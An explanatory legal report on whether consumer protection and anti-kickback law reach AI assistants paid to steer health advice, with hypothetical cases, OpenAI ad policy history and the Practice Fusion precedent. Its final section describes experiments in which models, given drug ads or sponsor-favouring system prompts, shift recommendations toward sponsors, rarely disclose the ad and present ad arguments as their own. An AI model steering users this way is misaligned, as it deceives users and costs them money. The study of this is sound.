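# Applying consumer protection law on health claims to AI assistants' advice

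## The question, the basic law and three test cases

Consumer protection law forbids businesses from misleading their customers or causing them serious harm that they could not have avoided. Most of it developed around advertisements, labels and salespeople. An AI assistant (a conversational AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers consumers' questions in generated text or speech) is not obviously any of these. But people now ask assistants which treatment to get, and the provider (the company that offers the assistant to the public) may earn money from a business that sells one of the treatments. Regulators, law firms or patients' organisations may then have to decide whether existing rules apply to an assistant that steers people toward expensive care. Steering here means designing or instructing an assistant so that its answers favour an aim other than the user's.

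### Who asks, and why the answers are hard to check

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the number at a little over 200 million, or one in four of more than 800 million regular users, with over 40 million asking on any given day. OpenAI was counting its own users, but independent US surveys also find that the habit is common. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The health-policy organisation KFF reported in March that 32% of adults had used them for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots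 for Health Information*, 2026). The lowest recent figure, one adult in four, comes from a survey that West Health (2026) ran with the pollster Gallup in the last three months of 2025.

People's reasons for using chatbots matter more here than the totals. In the Pew survey, 22% of all adults had used a chatbot to learn about treatments, 22% because it cost them little or nothing, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. For some of these people, the assistant is the only adviser. KFF found that 58% of adults who had used AI for advice on physical health later followed up with a doctor or other clinician, so roughly four in ten did not. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users said the advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. If any of these people then buy a treatment, the only clinician they meet may be the one selling it.

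Patients also struggle to judge what they buy. Someone who feels better three months after paying for a knee injection can't tell whether the injection worked, the arthritis pain eased on its own, or expecting relief brought some relief. Economists call such treatments credence goods because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after paying.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices, makes a similar distinction when choosing cases. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said that it would look closely before suing over a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants customers to come back has little reason to lie to them. A $5,000 procedure that a patient has once and cannot evaluate meets none of these conditions. Patients also can't reasonably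 do the checking themselves. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC acknowledged that consumers could in theory hire independent experts to test everything in advance, but said that this may cost too much to be practical.

A good assistant could narrow this gap by offering something like an expert's opinion free, but a bad one is hard to detect for the same reason that a bad treatment is. In the Pew survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, but this measures their impressions and is little evidence of accuracy. Only a third of the recent users in Gallup's survey said they trusted the information they got. In an older KFF poll, taken when 17% of adults used chatbots for health each month, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true chatbot information from false. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands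 to 26 new countries* reports that over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company now accepts some health advertising. In November, *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) described an offering for hospital groups.

### The basic legal terms

The main federal rule, Section 5 of the FTC Act (printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress kept the statute general on purpose. According to the FTC's 1980 statement, legislators thought a complete list of forbidden practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. Because the statute is general, it is reasonable to ask whether it applies to a technology that nobody had in mind when Congress wrote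 it, and the agency and the courts supply the working definitions.

**Deception** is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. For example, a shop deceives its customers if it advertises a cheap television that it does not intend to sell, to bring people in and sell them a more expensive one.

In 1983 the FTC collected most of the law behind the parts of that definition. "Likely to mislead" means the agency need not find anyone who was actually fooled. "Reasonable" means sellers are not liable for outlandish readings. For example, a bakery may sell Danish pastry made in Ohio, even if a few customers believe it came from Denmark. But if a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, the agency takes the viewpoint of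 an ordinary member of that group. It therefore judges the marketing of a cure to terminally ill people by its effect on them, since they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises.

The point must matter to the choice, a requirement lawyers call materiality. This is seldom hard to establish in health cases, because the FTC treats claims and omissions that significantly involve health or safety as material. Depending on the facts, it also presumes that information about whether a product works and what it costs is material. Omissions are harder to judge. A seller who leaves out a fact deceives people if the omission makes the rest of the message, or a reasonable expectation, misleading. In its statement, the FTC says explicitly that not every omission is deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped the buyer. An omission that is not deceptive may still break the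 separate ban on unfair practices. The basic test for deception has been stable for decades, and the FTC (2016) restated it in a policy on advertisements that look like something else.

**Net impression** is the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from a communication. If the headline of a diet-pill advertisement promises weight loss without dieting, and the small type recommends a low-calorie diet, the net impression is still that no diet is needed. The FTC looks at the whole advertisement or course of dealing, so an accurate sentence or a routine disclaimer may not be enough to correct a false headline.

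**Substantiation** is the evidence that an advertiser must hold before making an objective claim. A company that advertises a pillow as stopping snoring in nine out of ten users needs the supporting data on the day the advertisement first runs. This timing requirement appears in a passage of the FTC's health guidance quoted by the law firm Cohen Healthcare Law. An advertiser can therefore break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true, if it had no basis for the claim when it made it. The duty covers both stated and implied claims. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable" scientific evidence, a standard repeated in a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

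A **material connection** is a tie between a recommender and a seller that would affect how much weight people give the recommendation. For example, a runner has one if a shoe manufacturer pays them to praise its shoes online. Readers who knew about the payment would discount the praise somewhat, even if it was sincere and the shoes were excellent.

A practice is **unfair** if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC's statement cites a company that distributed free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get them, and a furnace company whose servicemen took apart customers' furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. Neither example requires a false statement, which is the main practical difference from deception. A practice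 can be both unfair and deceptive, as the Federal Reserve notes in its summary of the two tests.

The legal requirements for unfairness are stricter than the everyday word suggests. Injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health. Offence or distress ordinarily does not count, though a small harm to a large number of people can. The injury must also be weighed against any benefits. The 1980 statement gives the example of a seller who leaves out complex technical data, which makes comparison harder but may also keep the price down. It also lists ways sellers can hinder a free choice, including withholding critical price or performance information and promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. In a speech, the FTC (2003) recalled that in the 1970s it had used unfairness to legislate against whatever it saw as contrary to public policy, which alarmed Congress. The 1980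 statement narrowed the test, and Congress wrote the narrower version, including the weighing of benefits, into the statute in 1994. The agency then hardly used unfairness for the rest of the decade.

### Who enforces what

The FTC can act against nearly any business, with exceptions for banks, airlines and some others that have their own regulators. It can also act against a provider based abroad, because the U.S. Code extends the ban to conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States. When the agency has reason to believe that a company is breaking section 5, and thinks that a proceeding would serve the public, it can issue a complaint and hold a hearing. If it finds a violation, it orders the company to stop, and the company has sixty days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. A company can face civil penalties if it violates a final order or knowingly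 breaks one of the agency's rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Section 12 separately prohibits false advertisements for food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, and its jurisdiction overlaps with the FTC's. Under a long-standing agreement described in the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the FDA takes the lead on claims in labeling and the FTC on claims in advertising. Labeling includes the package, the leaflet inside and promotional material at the point of sale. *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, a commentary on the guidance by the law firm King & Spalding, notes one large exception, which is that advertising for prescription drugs falls outside the FTC's share. The commentary also notes that the FTC now warns companies that the agreement does not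 limit its jurisdiction, so a company cannot defend itself by arguing that the wrong agency brought the case.

Each US state has its own consumer protection act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and broadly resembles section 5. The state's attorney general enforces it, and in many states injured consumers can also sue under it.

In the European Union the central concept is the commercial practice, which is any conduct by a trader directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. EU directives set the rules, the member states write them into national law, and national authorities, such as Italy's competition authority, bring the cases. The European Commission mostly coordinates. A provider that offers the same assistant in all twenty-seven member states may therefore have to deal with several national authorities.

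### Three test cases

The cases below are hypothetical and use figures that make the arithmetic easy. In the two that involve payment, the provider has a revenue-sharing agreement, meaning it receives money that depends on whether users see, click, book or buy what a third party sells. Neither answer mentions the agreement.

*The unproven-treatment case.* A user with knee arthritis asks an assistant what to do about the pain. The assistant recommends a stem-cell injection at a clinic that charges $5,000. There is no good evidence that the injection works. The user books it, and the clinic pays the assistant's provider 10% of the price, or $500.

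*The costlier-equivalent case.* A user asks about treatment for a long-term condition. A telehealth company's subscription at $250 a month and a generic drug at $15 a month would work equally well. The assistant recommends the subscription, and everything it says about it is true. The telehealth company pays the assistant's provider $50 for each month the user stays subscribed. Over a year, the user spends $2,820 more than necessary and the provider earns $600. If 10,000 users follow the same advice, they overspend by $28.2 million and the provider earns $6 million.

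*The unpaid-error case.* The user with the bad knee asks the same question and gets the same recommendation for the $5,000 injection, in the same words, but this time nobody pays the provider. The assistant is wrong, perhaps because its developer trained it on text that included a lot of clinics' marketing.

The unproven-treatment case combines a payment with a bad medical claim. The costlier-equivalent case has only the payment, and the unpaid-error case has only the claim. A legal rule that covers only the unproven-treatment case therefore requires both. Whether or not the recommendation was paid for, the patient with the bad knee loses $5,000 and suffers whatever harm comes from delaying better care. The unproven-treatment case deliberately leaves open whether the contract between the clinic and the provider changed the assistant's answer. The contract doesn't prove that it did, because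 the assistant might have recommended the injection anyway.

An investigator with one of these conversations on the desk would start with the money, because contracts and payment records exist whether or not anyone can reconstruct how the assistant produced its answer. The questions then run in this order:

1. Does anyone pay the provider in connection with the recommended treatment, what triggers the payment, and is the payment itself legal?
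2. Does the payment change what the assistant recommends?
3. Does the answer count as advertising, or as a commercial practice, and which company is responsible for it?
4. What would a reasonable user take the answer to claim about the treatment, and did the responsible company hold adequate evidence for that claim beforehand?
5. If the claims are sound, does the silence about the payment or the cheaper option mislead users, or does the steering injure them in a way that they could not reasonably avoid?
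6. Do state consumer protection acts or EU rules cover conduct that federal law does not?
7. How can anyone prove a pattern when the assistant words every answer differently?
8. Which remedy would stop the practice, and which would compensate the people who paid?

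## How AI assistants earn money from health questions, and when the payment is illegal

An investigator who starts with how a provider is paid needs to know what triggers each payment. A provider has a reason to favour the most expensive treatment if it receives a tenth of the price, but little reason to favour one treatment over another if it receives the same sum whatever the user does next.

### Six ways to earn money from a health question

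With display advertising, an advertiser pays for views, usually at a price per thousand. The provider earns more by holding more conversations that can carry advertisements, and it earns the same whether the user then chooses surgery or a daily walk. Display advertising doesn't necessarily reward bad answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a single dominant provider that sells subscriptions and advertising, assumes that a more capable assistant better understands what users need and can therefore show them more useful advertisements.

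Under pay per click, the advertiser pays the provider only when a user follows the link, whether or not the user then buys anything. Advertisers compete for clicks in an auction, and those that stand to gain the most from a customer can bid the most. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reported that one known advertiser paid $1.72 per click in ChatGPT, when a click would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google. Few shops can afford that for long, but a clinic that sells a $5,000 injection can. If one visitor in 200 books, the clinic spends $344 on clicks for each patient, less than the $500 commission in the unproven-treatment case. Click prices can therefore favour expensive treatments even though no contract mentions a treatment's price.

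An affiliate commission is a share of the sale price, paid to the assistant's provider after the user buys. Both paid test cases use this model, which gives the provider the most direct reason to steer users. At 10%, the provider earns $500 on a $5,000 injection and $10 on a $100 exercise class.

An ordinary advertisement can also involve a commission, paid to the advertiser rather than to the AI provider. Comparison sites commonly buy clicks at a flat price and collect referral fees from the companies they list. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, found that one comparison site for financial products accounted for at least 13.56% of all the ads. An investigator who read only the provider's contracts would see the click price but not the referral fee.

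In-chat checkout lets the user buy without leaving the conversation. When OpenAI introduced its version, Instant Checkout, in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. Like a commission, such a fee rewards the company for sales. In-chat checkout also leaves a record linking a particular conversation to a particular purchase, which an ordinary advertisement may not.

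Partner apps are outside companies' services that run inside the assistant. OpenAI's health feature, for example, launched in January 2026 with connections to Weight Watchers and to Function, which sells laboratory tests. If the contract has the partner pay for each new customer, the fee works as a commission, while a fixed fee for access gives the assistant's provider no stake in what any one user buys. Even a partner that pays nothing benefits if the assistant opens its app instead of a competitor's.

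Finally, drugmakers can pay AI assistants to reach doctors. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions, is free to US clinicians and sells advertising, including to drug companies. One doctor's prescribing habits affect hundreds of patients, who don't see the advertisements.

### How health advertising came to ChatGPT

Senator Ed Markey wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on January 22, before the first advertisement ran. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), he said that using intimate conversations for targeted advertising raised serious privacy concerns, and he mentioned health questions among the things people share with ChatGPT.

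OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on February 9. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, might see ads labeled as sponsored below an answer. OpenAI said that ads "are not eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics like health". It also promised that ads would not influence answers, and the FTC could hold it to that promise.

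OpenAI narrowed the health exclusion within weeks. It published its first advertising policy in March, and in April medical advice was "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default", according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies*. On July 16, Horst (2026) reported in *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare*, a post for the health-data company IQVIA, that OpenAI might now consider some health advertisers, including hospitals, health insurers and dentists. Horst's information came from the advertising platform StackAdapt, and OpenAI's public policy did not yet mention the change. OpenAI added the eligible categories to the policy later that month.

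Meanwhile, the February announcement stayed online. Southern pointed out in August that OpenAI had updated it three times to announce new countries but had not corrected the passage about health. A user who looked up the rules there would have found a promise that the company had already relaxed.

WebMD Ignite, a marketing company for healthcare organisations, followed on November 24 with a service that plans and runs ChatGPT campaigns for US hospital groups. OpenAI alone decides which advertisers qualify, approves the advertisements and controls where they run. Pennic reports that the first campaign promotes cardiology at an academic medical centre, and that WebMD Ignite tests different wordings, locations and types of conversation. It also considers which services a hospital group most wants to expand. Such an agency may have its own duties under OpenAI's *Advertising terms*, which require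 intermediaries to use reasonable processes to check that their advertisers hold any required licences and comply with the law.

### What the current policy allows

OpenAI last updated the policy on November 20. It says that "we may allow ads from approved health advertisers in the US", case by case, in nine categories:

- hospitals and urgent care centres
- health insurance
- dental care
- eye care and vision products
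- diagnostic and other medical tests
- medical devices, wearables and apps sold to consumers
- dietary supplements
- cosmetic procedures, if they are minimally invasive
- campaigns that raise awareness of a disease without advocating a policy

OpenAI generally prohibits health advertising outside the United States. In all countries, it bans ads for unapproved medical products, "unsupported treatment claims" and "experimental or investigational therapies", so the clinic in the unproven-treatment case could not openly advertise its stem-cell injection. The nine categories also do not include prescription drugs or telehealth subscriptions. Drugmakers might still qualify through disease awareness, since they often pay for campaigns that describe a condition without naming the drug they sell for it.

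OpenAI has separate rules on which conversations may carry an advertisement. It excludes those about a "sensitive health condition" that the user, a relative or a close friend has, and those about serious mental distress in a specific person. It also excludes conversations that show emotional vulnerability, and gives a serious health condition as one example. A passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation.

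These rules leave many cases unclear. Someone who asks "What are the treatments for knee arthritis?" hasn't disclosed anyone's condition, so an ad could probably appear. Someone who writes "My arthritic knee keeps me awake" has disclosed their own, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether arthritis counts as sensitive. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, describes a broader exclusion, under which no ads appear near personal health conversations. The two pages are consistent only if OpenAI treats every personal health condition as sensitive.

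Snyder, an industry lawyer, had already objected in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for an association of advertising technology companies, that OpenAI's policy relied on vague terms such as "sensitive user journeys". OpenAI's November revision improved the policy by replacing that phrase with concrete examples, but it still relies heavily on the word "sensitive".

If several advertisers qualify, an auction picks among them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. The winner pays roughly the minimum needed to beat the runner-up, and a more relevant advertisement can win over a higher bid. OpenAI's system uses the current conversation and, if the user allows personalised ads, past chats.

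### What outsiders have measured

SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on July 23 and found advertisements on about 26% of them. In its healthcare category the share was 28.69%, against 2.64% in an earlier study of Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of Google search. The comparison is loose because the company used different prompts on a different date. The healthcare figure shows that a user shopping for healthcare on a free account had a substantial chance of seeing an advertisement. But SE Ranking chose the prompts for their commercial character and did not publish the list, so, as Southern notes, the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule on personal health conversations.

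A second group, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), examined who sees the ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. They had published an audit with Ro Encarnación in August. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts, and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers.

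Accounts that represented people from poorer neighbourhoods received more advertisements. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one fell by 2%. This compounds, so a $50,000 increase in income reduces the odds to a little over a third of what they were. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to rule one in or out. They could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers' choices might explain it, or the simulated conversations might have differed in ways that attracted more ads.

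The result is relevant to health because people who turn to an assistant to save money are also likely to be on the free plan. But the audit is better evidence about exposure to advertising in general than about health campaigns, because retail and information companies placed about 57% of the ads and the audit appeared only weeks after OpenAI published its list of eligible health categories. The ads in the audit were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had said they would be.

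### Other assistants, and arrangements that people fear

ChatGPT's advertising is better documented than most. Qiu and Mei compared what the main companies had publicly disclosed by May 2026:

| Service | Disclosed commercial arrangement | Where paid material appears |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads sold by view or by click | Below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads chosen using the whole conversation | Below the answer, with a sentence linking the ad to the conversation |
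| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping ads | Above or below the AI-written summary, and in some markets inside it |
| Meta AI | Shopping help, and use of chats to personalise ads elsewhere | No paid placement in chats disclosed |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the assistant | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads or unrequested product placements |

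Horst reports that Google ran a small US test of healthcare advertisements in AI Mode and AI Overviews in June. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea, but says it excludes conversations about health. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, notes that it is unclear how Meta will separate health topics from the rest. If the separation failed, someone who asked the assistant about a knee could see a clinic's advertisement in a different app days later, and nothing in the conversation would show that a payment was involved.

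None of the arrangements in the table is a commission on a medical treatment, and no consumer assistant is publicly known to take one. This is weak evidence that no such commission exists, since a private contract with a clinic would not appear in a company's public documentation. Qiu and Mei also found no public documentation of an open auction for placing sponsored content inside an assistant's generated text. Fear of commissions is common, however. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) imagines an assistant recommending an airline because the company behind the assistant gets "a kickback for every mention". Snyder warns that an undisclosed affiliate tie would be worse than an unlabelled advertisement because it would distort the advice itself. No provider has been caught doing what the two paid test cases describe, though one could easily do it.

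### The federal Anti-Kickback Statute

An airline may pay a travel site for bookings. In healthcare the same payment can be a crime, whatever the assistant told the patient. The main federal law is the Anti-Kickback Statute, which Congress passed in 1972 and broadened in 1977 to keep private payments from influencing what public health programmes buy. Prosecutors must prove the following:

1. *Something of value changed hands, or someone offered or asked for it.* The law calls this remuneration. It includes cash, gifts, free services and discounts, and both the payer and the recipient can be guilty.
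2. *The payment was in return for a referral or a recommendation.* The statute covers referring a patient, and also buying, ordering, arranging for or recommending an item or service. Several federal appeals courts have held that it is enough if one purpose of the payment was to obtain such business, even if the payment had legitimate purposes too.
3. *A federal health care programme could pay for the item or service, at least in part.* These programmes include Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and the military's health plans.
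4. *The person acted knowingly and willfully.* The person must have known that the conduct was wrongful. Since 2010, prosecutors have not had to show that the person knew about this particular statute.

Each violation carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The government can also bar the offender from federal health programmes. If a kickback results in a claim to Medicare, that claim counts as false under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss and lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf.

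Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone made a false statement, that the treatment was inferior, that a patient was injured, or that the payment changed the recommendation. This is a considerable advantage over a law based on deception when an assistant recommends the costlier of two equivalent treatments and everything it says is true.

### Practice Fusion

The closest precedent involves software that advised doctors. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave medical practices free software for patient records and earned money from advertising and deals with drug companies. The software also displayed clinical alerts, which suggested what to check or prescribe while a doctor was dealing with a patient. Doctors had reason to expect that these alerts reflected medical evidence.

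The Justice Department said in January 2020 that Practice Fusion had asked a large opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Practice Fusion told the manufacturer that the alert would pay for itself because doctors would prescribe more of its extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing staff then helped design the alert, which departed from accepted medical standards. According to court papers, the alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

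Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the kickbacks, and about $118.6 million settled civil claims. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and allegations that the company had obtained government certification for its software dishonestly, so only part of the $145 million was for the opioid deal. The court papers did not name the manufacturer, but it was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

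The Practice Fusion case shows that a software company without a medical licence can take an illegal kickback, and that the kickback can be payment for a recommendation on a screen. A drugmaker that paid an AI company to make its assistant for doctors suggest the drugmaker's product more often for Medicare patients would be repeating that arrangement, with the assistant in place of the alert. A labelled advertisement beside the answer is easier to defend, because doctors can see that somebody paid for it.

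The case is a limited precedent, though, because no court had to decide a disputed point of law. Practice Fusion admitted the facts and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges and drop them if the company keeps to its terms. The evidence was also unusually strong, since the company had promised in a written sales pitch that prescriptions would increase.

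### When paying for patients is ordinary advertising

Hospitals treat many Medicare patients and lawfully advertise to them on billboards and television. It is harder to decide when paid promotion becomes a paid recommendation, but courts have sided with sellers when the people they paid had no power over the doctor. In 2025, in *United States v. Sorensen*, the federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the conviction of a man who sold orthopaedic braces to Medicare patients. He had paid marketing companies to find interested patients and send their doctors draft prescriptions. The doctors rejected most of the drafts, and the court held that the payments were not kickbacks because the companies had neither authority nor improper influence over the doctors' decisions.

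A provider accused of taking a commission would cite *Sorensen* to argue that it only advertises. Prosecutors would answer that the statute covers "recommending", and that an assistant recommends a clinic when it hears one patient's symptoms and names that clinic. The patient may also go straight to the clinic on the assistant's advice, without an independent doctor who could refuse, as most doctors did in *Sorensen*. The prosecutors seem to have the better argument where the assistant gives personal advice, but the question is unsettled.

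In a 2019 advisory opinion, the inspector general of the US health department considered a website that let patients find and book doctors. The site charged doctors for clicks or for new patients' bookings and sold labelled sponsored listings. The inspector general saw a possible violation but chose not to seek penalties, partly because the site set its fees in advance at market rates, did not vary them with the amount of federally funded business, and did not aim its promotion at Medicare patients. Only the company that requested the opinion can rely on it, but the reasoning suggests that a hospital would be fairly safe buying a labelled cardiology advertisement in ChatGPT at an auction price per click, and would not be safe paying a percentage of the fee for each heart operation.

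### Patients who pay cash

The third element creates the statute's biggest gap. The statute doesn't apply if no federal programme could pay for the treatment, and patients pay for many expensive, poorly supported treatments themselves. A 2018 federal law extends similar rules to private insurance, but only for laboratories, addiction treatment and recovery homes.

Some states go further, including Florida, whose Patient Brokering Act prohibits anyone from paying or receiving a commission to bring patients to a healthcare provider, regardless of who pays for the care. The Act exempts services that give consumers free information about healthcare providers, but an assistant paid by commission would have difficulty meeting the conditions. The service must not steer the consumer to a particular provider or present itself as assessing illnesses, and its fees must not depend on a patient's potential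 value.

California prohibits doctors and other licensed professionals from paying for referrals. They may buy online advertising and booking services, provided the service doesn't recommend or endorse a specific professional. A second California law prohibits any person or company from recommending a doctor or hospital to a patient for profit, and anyone who charges a fee for the recommendation is presumed to be acting for profit. New York has a similar ban on for-profit medical referral services.

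Fee-splitting laws bar doctors from sharing their professional fees with outsiders, on the theory that someone with a share of the fee will press for more treatment. In New York, a doctor commits professional misconduct by giving an outside company a percentage of the practice's income in return for services. The penalty applies to the doctor's licence, so the rule can end a doctor's payment arrangement with an AI assistant's provider without penalizing the provider.

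### Drugmakers and their telehealth partners

In telehealth, the money may pass through several companies before it reaches an assistant. In 2024 Eli Lilly and Pfizer opened the websites LillyDirect and PfizerForAll, where visitors can read about a condition and then click through to an independent telehealth company. That company's clinicians can prescribe the drugmaker's product. Four senators, led by Dick Durbin, wrote to both drugmakers that October to ask how much they paid the telehealth companies and whether the arrangements amounted to kickbacks.

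In findings published in 2025, the senators concluded that the arrangements risked steering patients toward the sponsors' drugs. The companies replied that the clinicians decide independently and that nobody pays them for prescriptions. That defence depends on what triggers the payments. A fixed fee for running a service is easier to justify than a fee per prescription, although a telehealth company that wants its contract renewed may have a similar incentive under either fee. The inquiry had no power to decide whether anyone broke the law.

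A drugmaker's money could reach an AI assistant's provider through a telehealth company. The drugmaker might pay the telehealth company a fixed annual fee, and the telehealth company might pay the provider for each new patient. The provider could then truthfully say that it has no contract with any drugmaker. An investigator would need both contracts to see that the drugmaker's money may be funding the assistant's recommendation.

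### The two paid test cases

In the unproven-treatment case, the clinic pays the provider $500 because a user booked a $5,000 injection. The payment and its purpose are easy to show. The federal element probably fails, because it depends on whether Medicare could pay for the service, and Medicare does not generally cover unproven stem-cell injections in the knee. This is true even though the patient is 70 and has a Medicare card. The answer might change if the clinic also bills Medicare for the first consultation or a scan. Prosecutors could then argue that the $500 was also for referring the patient to those services, even if the contract describes it as a share of the cash price only.

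The same payment seems much more likely to be illegal under state law. Florida's act covers a 10% commission for bringing a patient to a clinic, even if the patient pays cash. In California, the assistant's provider would have to explain why its recommendation was not for profit. In New York, the doctor who shared the fee could face discipline.

In the costlier-equivalent case, whether the federal statute applies depends on who pays for the drug. It does not apply if the telehealth company sells everything for cash, bills no insurer and supplies only drugs that no federal programme covers. But if the $250 subscription covers only the consultations, and a pharmacy bills Medicare for the drug that the clinician prescribes, the $50 a month looks like payment for arranging a prescription at public expense. The payments could be criminal even if the provider's advice were accurate in every detail.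 If 1,500 of the 10,000 subscribers were on Medicare, the provider would collect $900,000 a year in these payments.

State law is harder to apply to the subscription than to the injection. Many telehealth companies manage the business of a separate medical practice that employs the doctors. A provider could therefore argue that it sent customers to a technology company, not patients to a doctor. Courts might disregard that structure, particularly if the $50 comes out of the doctors' fees, but an investigator would have to trace the money to show that it does.

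Where a state's rules bind only licensed professionals, or apply only to insured care, the assistant's provider may lawfully accept a commission on a cash sale. A case against the provider would then have to rest on what the assistant told the user and what it left out.

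## Does payment change the advice? The experiments

A commission gives a provider a reason to favour one treatment, but it can change the model's answer only if the sponsor's interest is somehow passed on to the model. The model might receive the sponsor's advertisement as part of its input, the text it works from when it writes a reply. Or the company running the assistant might write a request to favour the sponsor into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users don't normally see. Researchers test both routes by asking a model the same question with and without a sponsor. If the answers differ, sponsorship can change advice, but this doesn't show that a particular provider has let it.

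### Drug advertisements in the model's input

The most direct evidence on health comes from a controlled study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026. They gave 33 clinical cases written by physicians to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient, according to Jeannot's review of the paper for doctors, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026). Sometimes the model received only the case. At other times, a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid, came immediately before the case. The advertisement described the product without asking the model to recommend it.

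Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of a model and a case, the model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

The models mostly switched between drugs that were all appropriate for the patient. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The result therefore fits the costlier-equivalent case much better than the unproven-treatment case, but Omar's team did not examine costs, so the study doesn't show that patients would have paid more. Because most switches were between appropriate drugs, a reviewer who checked only whether each answer followed clinical guidance could miss the influence entirely.

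In a subset of responses written as free text, the models mentioned the advertisement 29.9% of the time, so users would usually not have learned about it from the answer. Jeannot reports rates from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a model picked the advertised drug, its explanation repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers, so a patient would have read the drugmaker's selling points as the assistant's own reasons.

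The effect differed widely between companies. Jeannot reports that the advertisement raised the drug's share by more than 20 percentage points in all three of Google's Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the study. Language models evidently don't have to be swayed by such an advertisement, and an average over 12 of them is a poor guide to how any one assistant will behave.

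The experiment put the advertisement directly into the model's input and asked one question per conversation. ChatGPT shows its advertisements below the answer, and OpenAI says they don't influence the answer. An advertisement the model never receives can't affect its answer in this way, but promotional text on a web page the assistant reads during a search could. Microsoft Copilot adds a sentence linking the advertisement to the conversation, so some part of that system must process both, though not necessarily before Copilot writes the answer. The team did not test specialised medical tools, so the results don't show how OpenEvidence, which carries drug companies' advertising, would behave.

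### When the company asks the model to favour a sponsor

A system prompt is a more direct way to steer a model's advice. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as the booking assistant on a travel site. The system prompt named airlines that paid the site a commission and suggested, but did not require, that the model favour them. The model then had to recommend one of two flights. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), who later repeated the tests in *Just Ask for a Table*, report that the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable unsponsored one $500 to $700. This is close to the costlier-equivalent case, with flights in place of treatments.

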